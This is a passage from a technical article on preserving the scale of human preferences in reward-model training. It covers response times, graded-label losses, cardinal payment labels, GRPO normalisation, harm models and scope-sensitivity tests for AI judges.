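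Several of the weights look wrong. In the European results, profound intellectual disability has a weight of 0.213, compared with 0.365 for one form of chronic back pain. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that people may not think of someone with an intellectual disability as ill, so asking who is "healthier" could understate the loss. Salomon and colleagues deliberately measured only loss of health, not other effects on a person's welfare. A developer estimating the stakes of an AI error would usually need to include those effects.

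The weights also depend heavily on how the states are described. In 2010, a treated spinal cord injury below the neck had a weight of 0.047. The European survey added incontinence to the description, and the weight was 0.298, more than six times as high. The respondents were different too, but 82% of the weights for states with unchanged descriptions stayed within the 2010 margins of error. If raters judged AI errors from written descriptions of the consequences, leaving out a symptom could change their labels just as much.

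National differences in severity weights can be large even when the ranking is similar. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* reports a survey of 37,318 people, whose weights correlated highly with the 2013 global weights but differed from them by more than a factor of two for 55 of the 226 comparable health states.

### What response times add

Trade-off questions take effort, so researchers have looked for signs of preference strength that raters give without being asked. One candidate is response time, since people often decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally.

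The *drift-diffusion model* describes this mathematically. Evidence starts at zero and moves randomly up and down while drifting towards the better option. The rater chooses when the evidence reaches a threshold, +*a* for one option or −*a* for the other. In the version that recent machine learning papers use, the speed of the drift, *v*, equals the difference in value between the options. The model then predicts:

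P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The first equation is the Bradley-Terry formula with a different scale. The second provides information where choices no longer do, as the following values for *a* = 1 show.

| Difference in value, *v* | Better option chosen | Average decision time |
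|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.17 |

Choices can hardly distinguish a difference of 3 from one of 6, but the average decision time is half as long at 6.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) estimates *v*/*a* by counting each choice as +1 or −1 and dividing the average choice by the average decision time. In one test, the researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to participants in three datasets of human choices, simulated further choices and times, and had an algorithm look for each person's favourite option within a time limit. The algorithm made fewer mistakes when it used the decision times. However, the simulated people followed the drift-diffusion model by construction, and real raters may not. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) extends the same ratio to other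 models of how people decide.

Averaging requires repeated answers to the same question, which preference datasets rarely contain. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) avoid this by training a reward model on individual choices and response times. Their method first makes rough estimates of the rewards and expected times, then uses a penalty designed so that small mistakes in those estimates barely affect the final rewards. They prove that, for simple reward models, error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when training on choices alone, but much more slowly with their method. The method also did better in a test on a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, but a scoring model supplied the preferences, and the researchers simulated the choices and times.

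Response times could also help when raters disagree, as they did about the cooking assistant's peanut warning. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give very fast choices more weight, so the people with an allergy would count for more. They prove that this recovers the population's average preference even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice, provided everyone has the same decision threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that response times let a reward model adapt to unfamiliar raters when choices alone can't.

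Echenique and colleagues tested their method on real response times from 98 people who chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They compared its estimate of how the group traded money against delay with the average of individual estimates. With 5,000 choices, the similarity was about 0.998 (1 is perfect), a small improvement over 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The similarity measure ignores the overall scale of the estimates, so it doesn't test whether response times recover the strength of the preferences. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, although recording them would cost very little.

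### ResponseRank on real annotations

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes much less about how people decide. It groups comparisons that should have similar response times, for example because the same person judged texts of similar length. Within each group, it ranks them from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. Only the order of the times matters, so a rater who is twice as slow as everyone else causes no problem.

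Kaufmann and colleagues tried it with several signs of preference strength.

| Task | Sign of strength | ResponseRank compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial choices | Simulated response times | Same performance with 61% to 83% of the data |
| Chatbot answers | Agreement among four raters | 55.6 against 52.6 |
| Chatbot answers | Raters' own "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 against 52.6 |
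| Chatbot answers | Real response times | 47.2 against 52.6 |
| Chatbot answers | Random order | 47.7 against 52.6 |
| Simulated robots and driving | True difference in reward | Higher final reward in three of four tasks |

(The scores for chatbot answers are percentages on RewardBench 2. The advantage from raters' own labels was too small to distinguish from chance, and many of the differences in the robot and driving tasks were within the margin of error.)

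The favourable results for response time came from simulated times. Real response times did no better than random rankings, and both did worse than ignoring preference strength. Adding an uninformative measure of strength can therefore damage a reward model that would otherwise have been adequate.

Kaufmann and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. For a typical rater, the correlation between response time and text length was 0.47, so the times partly measured how much there was to read. The correlation between response time and agreement among raters, the best available sign of preference strength, was only −0.05. Raters in this dataset also had to grade the strength of their preference and explain it, and the recorded time included that work. Times from a task with a single click might be more informative, but the researchers had no such dataset of AI answers to test.

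### Speed and stakes

Even perfectly recorded response times may measure how easily raters see a difference instead of how much it matters. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which recorded how 30 people chose between phone contracts, assumes that response time depends on how easily people can distinguish two options. That ease may roughly match how much more one phone contract is worth than another, but it often won't match the difference in worth between two AI answers.

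Suppose raters reject a misspelling 99% of the time after two seconds, and a dosing error 99% of the time after a minute looking up the dose. With choices coded as +1 or −1, the average choice is 0.98 in both cases. Dividing by the average time gives 0.49 for the misspelling and 0.016 for the dosing error, so the misspelling appears to matter 30 times as much.

Caution can cause a similar mistake. Raters who realise that an answer could hurt a child may want more evidence before they choose, which raises the threshold *a*. If *v* is 3 and the threshold doubles from 1 to 2, the average decision takes twice as long and the estimate *v*/*a* halves, so the raters' concern about the stakes makes their preference look weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues also cite evidence that people sometimes decide slowly because they value both options highly and find them hard to reconcile.

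Response times don't remove the problem of unequal noise either. The estimators fix the random movement of the evidence at the same level for every prompt. If the difference in value, the random movement and the threshold are all ten times as large on medical prompts, the choices and times stay the same. Times can help distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one when nearly everyone agrees, but the result is still in units of noise.

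Researchers could test how much response times reveal about stakes by varying the stakes and visibility of errors separately. They would write pairs of answers of equal length, in which one answer contains an error that is either trivial or dangerous, and either obvious or hard to spot. An obvious, dangerous error might be advice to give a child the whole bottle of medicine, and a trivial one that is hard to spot might be the wrong publication year for a novel. One group of raters would choose the better answer with a single click. Another group would find the error as quickly as possible, to measure how visible it is. If the first group is not faster on dangerous errors than on equally visible trivial ones, the times contain no useful information about stakes. If it is consistently faster, response times could help compare errors of similar visibility, but a developer would still need trade-offs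 or expert estimates to learn how much worse one error is than another.

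## Training on graded labels without losing their scale

A developer may learn from trade-offs or expert estimates that one error is 500 times as bad as another, and then lose that ratio in training. Whether the reward model learns the ratio depends on the loss function, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Even if it does, the ratio's effect on the language model's behaviour depends on how the reinforcement learning algorithm processes the scores.

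### Four ways to use a strength label

Suppose two pairs of answers have strength labels of 1 and 10. Let *s* be the label, *m* the reward margin between the chosen and the rejected answer, and P(*m*) the Bradley-Terry probability of the rater's choice. The four main losses treat the two pairs very differently.

| Loss | Penalty | Initial push, labels 1 and 10 | Margin after training, labels 1 and 10 |
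|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | −ln P(*m*) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.6 and 4.6 |
| Required margin | −ln P(*m* − *s*) | 0.73 and 1.0 | 5.6 and 14.4 |
| Weighted | −*s* × ln P(*m*) | 0.5 and 5 | 4.6 and 6.9 |
| Regression | (*m* − *s*)² | 2 and 20 | 1 and 10 |

(The push is how fast the penalty falls as the margin widens. The last column assumes that each pair trains alone, from a margin of zero, for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.)

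The plain Bradley-Terry loss ignores the label. The required-margin loss, which Meta introduced with its Llama 2 models, subtracts the label from the margin between the two responses' scores, so the penalty stays high until the margin exceeds the label. If one pair is labeled 10 and another is labeled 1, and both margins start at zero, the loss at first pushes the first pair's margin up only 1.4 times as hard, but it keeps pushing for much longer. The label acts as a floor. Nothing pulls a margin back down once it has passed its label, so the final ratio between the two margins depends on when training stops.

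The weighted loss multiplies each pair's penalty by its label, so a label of 10 has the same effect as copying the row ten times. A pair labeled 10 starts with ten times the gradient of a pair labeled 1, but its margin ends up only about 2.3 (ln 10) wider, because the gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. If each pair instead had 100 raters and 99 of them agreed, both margins would settle at 4.6 regardless of the weights.

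The weights do affect which pair the network fits better when it can't fully fit both. This is useful in DPO, where the loss acts directly on the language model. It is less useful for a separate reward model, because the next stage of training uses the margins but not the weights.

Only regression trains the model toward margins of 1 and 10, and it penalizes any margin that overshoots. But it is sensitive to large labels. Before training, the penalty on the stronger pair is 100 times the penalty on the weaker one, so a rater who types an extra zero can distort the whole model.

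### What reward models use in practice

In 2024, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia compared these approaches on their graded preference data, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Plain Bradley-Terry and the required margin both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, and their new weighted loss scored 92.7. Regression scored 93.0, though it predicted each answer's helpfulness rating rather than the labelled difference between two answers. The team's best result without further adjustment, 93.7, came from training on the ratings first and then on the weighted comparisons.

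The gaps are small, and each reported score is the best of several saved versions of the model on the same test. The three losses also made no visible difference when used for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the resulting models won between 52.6% and 52.9% of comparisons, with margins of error of about three points.

RewardBench also checks only the order of two answers, so it can't show which loss preserves scale. If a model gives a margin of 1 to a pair that raters graded 3 ("much better"), the penalty is 2.13 under the required-margin loss and 0.94 under the weighted loss. In the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues count the higher penalty as a fault, because the model has already picked the right answer and training could push it away from a correct prediction. For a developer who wants to preserve the scale, however, a margin of 1 on such a pair is an error, and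 the higher penalty is appropriate.

Nvidia kept the weighted loss for its next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the loss to train reward models on more than 40,000 graded pairs, and the best scored about ten points higher than earlier models on two harder tests. The data also show a risk of weighting by grade. Annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better", while those from a second vendor, who rated the non-English prompts, gave many more grades near zero. The researchers suspect that the first vendor trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the non-English prompts were easier. If the first explanation is right, the weighted loss gives English prompts more influence because of how a vendor trained its annotators.

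Other developers have used a wider range of weights than 1 to 3, but the numbers are just as arbitrary. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes the scheme used for another reward model, INF-ORM. GPT-4o judged how much better each chosen answer was, and the developers gave "slightly better", "better" and "much better" weights of 1, 3 and 10.

Many leading reward models still use no strength labels. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses and found that plain Bradley-Terry had the best average. Its successor, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), classifies its models as Bradley-Terry, and the best one averaged 88.6 over seven tests. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from September 2026, uses one of these models as its source of rewards.

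In a newer approach, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Binary Preferences*) treat the grades as ordered categories and fit the thresholds between them together with the reward model. A margin above the highest threshold predicts "much better", a margin between the top two predicts "better", and so on. Because the thresholds are learned, nobody has to decide in advance whether "much better" means 3 or 10.

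They fitted thresholds to the older models too, then tested how well each method predicted the grades of 448 held-out pairs. The new method came within one grade 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the required margin and 37.1% for the weighted loss. The poor result for the weighted loss fits the arithmetic above, since weights barely change the margins.

This is the best evidence so far that the choice of loss affects how much information about preference strength a reward model retains. Two of the paper's other results are harder to interpret. When the new model ranked a pair wrongly, its average margin was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for plain Bradley-Terry. But the method penalizes large thresholds, which probably shrinks the margins on correctly ranked pairs too. RewardBench scores also hardly changed when the researchers moved every training label by one grade. They interpret this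 as robustness, but it also means that a good score on such a test is weak evidence that the grades were right.

Learned thresholds can't supply information that the grades lack. If raters grade a response "much better" whether it avoids a fatal error or an embarrassing one, those grades give the model no basis for separating the two cases.

The other recent change is the use of *generative reward models*, which write a critique before judging. In Nvidia's tests, they ranked answers slightly better than the Bradley-Terry models but needed more than 100 times as much computation. *RRC* (2026) trained both kinds on the same preference data and found that the generative model was much better at ranking. Using its outputs as scores in reinforcement learning brought only marginal gains, so better ranking evidently doesn't guarantee better-spaced scores.

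### When regression finds the best model

Whitfill and Slocum prove that willingness to pay can identify the best model, which ordinal labels can't always do. Their method fits a reward model by regression on the stated amounts, then picks the feasible language model with the highest average reward. With enough data, it always returns the model the developer prefers.

The proof starts from the scores that the four axioms guarantee exist. If a dollar is always worth the same amount, the most the developer would pay to replace one answer with another equals the difference between their scores. Regression on these amounts therefore recovers all the information in the scores that is needed to choose a model.

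The result needs several assumptions besides the axioms:

- The labels cover every prompt and every pair of answers.
- The amounts are the developer's own true valuations.
- The value of a dollar doesn't depend on how much the developer has already spent.
- The reward model can fit the amounts, and training finds the best feasible model.

No dataset covers every pair, so the reward model has to generalise from similar ones. Squared error fits the average label, so random mistakes in the amounts cancel out over many labels if they are too high as often as they are too low.

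Scope insensitivity doesn't cancel out, because it shifts every label in the same direction. If raters' payments had the elasticity of 0.22 from the drinking-water survey, raters would pay only about 4.6 times as much to prevent an error that harms 1,000 patients as to prevent the same error harming one. A language model that corrects five single-patient errors would then score higher than one that corrects the error affecting 1,000, even if the regression reproduced the raters' amounts perfectly.

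### Three training experiments

Whitfill and Slocum tested the idea in three ways. They used a version of DPO that replaces the usual loss with a regression loss, which trains the implied reward difference between two answers to match the label.

In the first test, two models differed on only three prompts. Labelers chose the better answer to each prompt, said what they would pay for it, and then said which model they preferred overall. The algorithm adjusted only the share of each model in a mixture. In this setup, plain DPO in effect favours whichever model wins more prompts, and regression favours the one with the larger total payment.

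Regression favoured the model the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The reported percentages imply that regression alone was right in 32 of these, DPO alone was right in 4, and the labeler had no preference in the other 12.

That is good evidence that the payments contain information about priorities across prompts, but it has two weaknesses. The researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, which tends to exaggerate an effect. And labelers supplied both the payments and the final choices, so if they ignored how many people an error would affect, they probably did so both times, and the two answers would still agree.

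The second test trained a real language model, Mistral-7B, on preferences simulated by a reward model that scored pairs of answers. Regression used the exact difference between the scores, while DPO used only which answer scored higher. Regression raised the model's reward by about 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was greatest on pairs with large score differences.

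Whitfill and Slocum conclude that cardinal labels would be worth collecting even if a developer could collect only a tenth as many. Their simulation can't support that conclusion for human labels, because its labels had no errors and the same reward model both supplied the labels and measured the results. It does show roughly what perfect cardinal labels would be worth, which is useful as an upper estimate for human ones.

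The third test repeated the training with the real payments in CardinalPrefs.

| Measure | DPO | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, differences of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

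(Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model, rated the importance of each difference and classed it as substance or style.)

Regression did about as well overall, better where labelers would pay more, and worse on style. Worse style is usually worth accepting in exchange for better substance.

Both models did poorly in absolute terms, however. They favoured the preferred answer at close to the 50% rate expected from guessing, and fell below that rate on differences of substance. On Arena-Hard, their scores of 3.8% and 5.9% amount to about 19 and 30 wins on 500 prompts. A rough 95% range for the difference runs from −0.6 to 4.8 percentage points, so the improvement could be due to chance. For comparison, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter model scored 85% on the same test in 2024.

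The results also vary a lot with the setting that controls how far training may move the model. With a looser setting, regression favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With a tighter one, both fell to 34%. Regression did better than DPO on the payment-weighted measure at all three settings, which is somewhat reassuring, but a method this sensitive to one setting needs testing on larger models and with repeated runs.

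### How optimisation makes large and small errors equal

Suppose regression works, and the reward model scores a flawless answer 0, an answer with a misspelling −0.2 and an answer with the dosing error −100. The next stage can still erase the difference between the two errors.

One widely used algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to train a model on mathematics. The language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and GRPO gives each answer an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

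advantage = (reward − average reward for the prompt) / standard deviation of rewards for the prompt

If one answer to the medicine prompt is flawless and the other has the dosing error, their average reward is −50 and the standard deviation is 50, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Two summaries of the novel, one with the misspelling, have an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so their advantages are also +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two answers per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

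Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of answers to the same prompt but not the difference in scale between prompts. If one answer in a group of eight contains an error and the rest are flawless, its advantage is −2.6 whether the error is a wrong dose or a misspelling. If four of the eight contain the error, each of those four gets −1. An answer is therefore penalized more for a misspelling that occurs once in eight answers than for a dosing error that occurs in half of them.

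Multiplying the rewards on dangerous prompts by a severity weight has no effect if the training method then divides each prompt's rewards by their standard deviation. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that a multiplier shared by all the answers to a prompt scales their standard deviation by the same factor, so the division cancels it. A developer has to apply the weight after the division or drop the division.

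### Why developers divide, and what happens when they stop

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) explains that without the division, very large advantages can make training unstable and very small ones make it slow.

*Vision-Language-Action Autonomous Driving Agent with Language-based Memory* (2026) found that this division helped to train a driving agent. The differences in reward ranged from about 0.02, for a tenth of a metre of error in the planned path, to 1, for more than five metres. Dividing let small improvements count alongside large ones, an effect the developers wanted but one that is harmful when large differences represent danger.

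Dropping the division can also fail when several rewards compete. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small model to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. The format was right in 76% of outputs with the division and in none without it, although task accuracy was nearly the same.

Other results favour dropping the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that answers became both better and more varied without it when a Bradley-Terry-style model supplied the rewards. The proposed explanation is that the division amplifies noise. If eight summaries are equally good and their scores differ only through small random errors in the reward model, dividing by the spread of those scores makes the errors affect training as much as real differences in quality would. *RAGEN-2* (2026) likewise shows mathematically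 that noise in the updates grows as the spread in rewards shrinks.

The clearest evidence that the division damages magnitudes comes from forecasting. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained a model to predict events under scoring rules that reward honest probabilities. With the division, the model's probabilities became steadily worse and too extreme, although it picked the most likely outcome about as often as without it.

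*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the average but leaves out the division. The paper removes it because in mathematics, where an answer earns 1 or 0, the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Leaving it out has the side effect of preserving the ratio of 500 between the dosing error and the misspelling.

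A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of all the rewards in a training batch. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this option and the other two. Dividing this way scales every gap between rewards in a batch by the same factor, but the factor varies between batches, so a misspelling would get a much stronger signal in a batch of book summaries than in one that includes a dosing error. Large batches with a steady mix of topics reduce this problem, and a fixed divisor for the whole run removes it. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) argues against dividing by the batch's standard deviation as well, because it amplifies noise once the model has learned most of what it can from the training data.

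*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also describes a method that keeps the division but draws prompts in proportion to their spread, so that the two effects cancel on average. In the example, the medicine prompt would appear 500 times as often as the novel prompt, and each appearance would have the same strength. Severity would then affect how often the model is trained on a prompt, without making any single update dangerously large. But the method has to estimate each prompt's spread from past answers, and those estimates are noisy and out of date.

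### Clipping and squashing

Developers may also limit the rewards themselves. *Clipping* replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit. *Squashing* passes rewards through a function, such as tanh, that flattens at both ends.

| Treatment of rewards | Gap for the dosing error | Gap for the misspelling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the prompt's average only | 100 | 0.2 | 500 |
| Also divide by the batch's spread | 2.3 | 0.005 | 500 |
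| Clip at −5 | 5 | 0.2 | 25 |
| Squash with tanh | 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Divide by each prompt's spread | 2 | 2 | 1 |

(The batch contains only the four answers in the example.)

A reward of −100 may be a mistake by the reward model, and clipping keeps one such mistake from outweighing hundreds of correct scores. Clipping high rewards also reduces the gain from an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model. Clipping makes rewards easier to learn too, as in Christiano and colleagues' Atari games.

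With a limit of −5, the most serious errors all get the same reward, whether they were worth −100 or −10,000, and each counts as much as 25 misspellings. A developer can reduce the damage by limiting only high rewards, since an answer can easily be 10,000 units worse than flawless but can hardly be that much better. Dividing every reward by a fixed number first, so that the worst plausible error just fits within the limit, also preserves the ratios, but it shrinks the smallest differences so much that training on style slows down.

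Many algorithms, including GRPO, also stop rewarding an update once the probability of a piece of text has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20%, from its value when the model wrote the answer. If training passes over the same answers several times, the dosing error and the misspelling may both reach that limit, and the larger advantage then has no further effect until the model writes new answers.

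### Keeping stakes out of the preference score

Given how many steps can compress a score, a developer may prefer to represent serious harm separately. One way is to train a *harm model* on judgments of what each answer could do to someone, and to combine it with the ordinary reward model:

total reward = preference score − λ × predicted harm

Here λ sets how much preference score the developer will give up to avoid one unit of harm. The main benefit is that raters can judge tone while experts judge doses. Ordinary preference data often can't teach a model about harm. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers before anyone rated them.

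A harm model needs its own training, checks and labels, and the labels must be cardinal for the same reasons as an ordinary reward model's. Its scores must also keep their scale during GRPO. If the developer divides the predicted harm by its standard deviation within each prompt, as GDPO does with each of its rewards, a mild risk on one prompt will count as much as a lethal one on another.

Choosing λ is difficult, so some developers may prefer to set a limit, such as at most one dangerous answer in 10,000. Training can then adjust λ automatically, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The developer then doesn't have to decide how many misspellings are as bad as one overdose. But the limit is still a judgment about stakes, and it counts every answer above the threshold for "dangerous" equally. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, the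 developer would also have to review about 30,000 answers and find no dangerous ones.

A stricter option is to block any answer that the harm model flags, however high its preference score, so that charm or clarity can't make up for a wrong dose. The drawback is that this also blocks safe answers. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and the harm model catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of safe answers. Out of 10,000 answers, it would block 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and about 100 safe ones. People who ask medical questions would probably lose the most good answers, since safe and dangerous advice about doses look alike.

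*Severity weights* are simpler because they don't require a second model. Experts estimate the stakes of each prompt or pair, and the developer multiplies the training loss on that prompt or pair by the estimate. The weights can come from the kind of audit that compares harms in lost minutes. They work best with DPO or another method that trains the language model directly, since weighting the loss of a separate reward model mostly changes which pairs that model fits.

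Large differences in weight make a dataset less informative. Suppose 500 of 50,000 pairs have a weight of 500 and the rest have a weight of 1. The 500 pairs then hold 83% of the total weight, and the whole dataset is only about as informative as 717 equally weighted pairs, by a standard formula (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares). One mislabelled dosing pair would count as much as 500 correct spelling pairs. Having two or three experts check each of those 500 heavily weighted labels would reduce that risk and cost far less than relabelling the other 49,500.

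## Testing a reward model or AI judge for sensitivity to size

A developer who has trained a reward model on severity labels still has to test whether the model gives larger margins when an error would harm more people. An *AI judge*, a language model that developers prompt to score or compare answers in place of human raters, needs the same test. Standard benchmarks don't provide it, because they only count how often a scorer puts two answers in the right order. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) objects that this treats every wrong ordering as equally harmful. Its alternative measures account for how much each mistake would disrupt training. They usually predicted the quality of the trained language model better, though sometimes still weakly. But they don't measure harm to people, so a developer needs another test, which can be adapted from the scope test used in willingness-to-pay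 surveys.

### Building the test

Suppose a prompt asks for the dosing instructions on a leaflet that a clinic will give to 10 families. One answer has the right dose, and the other has ten times that dose. The developer records the reward margin between them, then repeats this with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 families in the prompt. The two answers stay the same because the number appears only in the prompt, and anything the reward model adds equally to both scores cancels out of the margin.

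The rest of the prompt must also stay the same, because small changes in description can have large effects. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used AI models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for features such as a harbour view. A longer description of the view nearly doubled the amount for one model and more than quadrupled it for two others.

Three controls make the results easier to interpret:

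- **An irrelevant number.** The leaflet always goes to 10 families, but its print-job number changes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the margin rises here too, the scorer is responding to large numbers in general.
- **The same size in other words.** The prompt describes 1,000 families as 50 clinics with 20 families each. The margin should hardly change.
- **No harm.** The leaflet is a practice draft that nobody will receive. The remaining margin shows how much the scorer penalises the mistake itself.

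*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) used a related control when asking a model to choose between money now and more money later. The control multiplied both sums by the same factor, changing the dollar amounts but not their ratio.

The result from one leaflet could depend on its wording, so the developer might write 40 such cases, covering medicine, electrical repairs and food safety, and estimate the elasticity in each. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a margin of error of about 0.03.

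Testers also need to ask an AI judge each question several times, with the answers in both orders. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) collected 60 responses to each moral dilemma, using three question forms, two orders and ten repeats. They then added vivid descriptions of suffering, spelled out the benefits of breaking a rule, or replaced strangers with family members. The outcomes and the number of people stayed the same, but most of the 22 models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

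The study also compared the models with 132 people. One model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but for two of the three kinds of rewording, its answers shifted more like people's answers than did those of models that had agreed with people more often. So a judge that agrees with human raters on ordinary cases may still respond differently from them when the number of victims changes.

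### A worked result

Suppose the test gives these average margins:

| Number in the prompt | Margin when it counts families | Margin when it is a print-job number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The margin rises by 30% while the number of families grows a hundredfold, so the elasticity is ln(2.6/2.0) / ln(1,000/10), or about 0.06. Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change this figure, so it can be used to compare reward models with different scales.

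The print-job control accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6 rise. Without that 0.2, the margin rises from 2.0 to 2.4, and the elasticity falls to 0.04.

The no-harm control could instead raise the estimated elasticity. If the margin is 1.4 when nobody will receive the leaflet, the part that depends on people doubles from 0.6 to 1.2, which gives an elasticity of 0.15 before any correction for the print-job effect. That figure describes the scorer's response to people more accurately, but later training uses the whole margin, so 0.06 is the better guide to what the language model will learn.

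### When a flattening curve is a fault

These margins grow logarithmically, rising by 0.3 with every tenfold increase. That alone doesn't prove that the scorer is faulty, since stakes can grow more slowly than size. The margins correspond to Bradley-Terry choice probabilities of 88%, 91% and 93%. If raters reject the wrong dose about that often, the reward model has predicted their choices correctly, and its training data never contained the missing information about stakes.

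Judging whether the curve is a fault requires a reference to compare it with, and the simplest is the developer's own estimate of the stakes. If every family matters equally, the part of the margin that depends on families should grow in proportion to their number, which means an elasticity of 1.

Another check is to split the same harm across several prompts. Suppose the clinic prints ten leaflets with the same wrong dose, each for 100 different families, instead of one leaflet for all 1,000. The same people receive the same bad advice, but the ten margins of 2.3 add up to 23, while the single leaflet has a margin of 2.6. Training that adds rewards across prompts would give the harm nearly nine times as much weight when it is split across ten prompts. That is a fault even if harm to the thousandth family matters less than harm to the first.

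Gambles can help show whether the curve reflects how a judge values outcomes or only how it uses the rating scale. The developer asks which leaflet to correct first, one that will certainly reach *N* families or one that has an equal chance of reaching 10 or 1,000. As *N* rises, a judge that values outcomes logarithmically should switch to the certain leaflet at 100, while one that counts every family equally should switch at 505, the average of 10 and 1,000. If a judge's ratings are logarithmic but its choices switch near 505, the rating scale is probably causing the compression.

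*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ran a broader version of this check. It estimated how strongly 23 language models favoured various outcomes, including gambles such as a 50% chance of $100. In more capable models, the value of a gamble was closer to the average value of its outcomes. This suggests that the estimated values are fairly consistent, but a consistent model can still place too little value on additional lives.

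A weaker standard is that the whole should be worth at least as much as any of its parts. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied this standard to a survey about cleaner rivers, asking six language models to advise a household on voting for a clean-up that would raise its taxes. Some versions covered only the local watershed, and others covered a region containing it that was about 25 times as large. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave the region a lower value than the local watershed in five of eight comparisons. The two newest, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored.

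Alexander and Kling gave the models the role of adviser because recommending a lower payment for an option that provides strictly more is then a mistake, whatever the adviser's own tastes. They warn that passing the test shows only coherence. For one type of improvement, Sonnet 5's votes implied a value of $1,155 a year for the local watershed and $1,463 for the whole region, an elasticity of about 0.07. The small difference could reflect a household caring most about water near its home. However, the model also valued the same improvement in one distant watershed at $462, which brings the total for the two watersheds to $1,617, more than for the entire region.

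### Ratings given alone and together

The most direct evidence on how language models rate different amounts comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Marks and Vollberg told models they had won or lost between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, and asked how this would feel on a scale from −50 to +50. They then fitted curves in which the rating grows as the amount raised to some power, and this exponent is an elasticity.

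| How the models rated the amounts | Models | Exponent | Effect of a 60-fold larger sum on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each in a separate prompt | 9 | 0.01 to 0.37 | 1.04 to 4.5 times |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings visible | 2 | 0.34 to 0.56 | 4 to 10 times |
| All in one prompt | 2 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 35 to 55 times |

(The last column follows from the exponents.)

The models often gave even tiny sums nearly the highest rating when they rated each sum alone. The two models that Marks and Vollberg tested in every format, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, had exponents of only about 0.16 to 0.20 in separate prompts. When these models saw the amounts together, their ratings became nearly proportional to the amounts, much as people give more weight to hard-to-judge quantities when they compare options. The same pattern appeared when the models rated percentage changes in share prices.

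Putting everything in one prompt also changed the output format to a list of numbers, which alone could have led the models to spread out their ratings. The version with earlier ratings visible kept the one-at-a-time format and still produced higher exponents, so comparison probably explains at least part of the change.

The models could also use the amounts when they made choices. Five of the nine, including the two that Marks and Vollberg tested in every format, took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where it was worth more on average than the sure sum, and in at most 10% of trials where it was worth less. So their compressed ratings don't show that they couldn't tell large sums from small ones.

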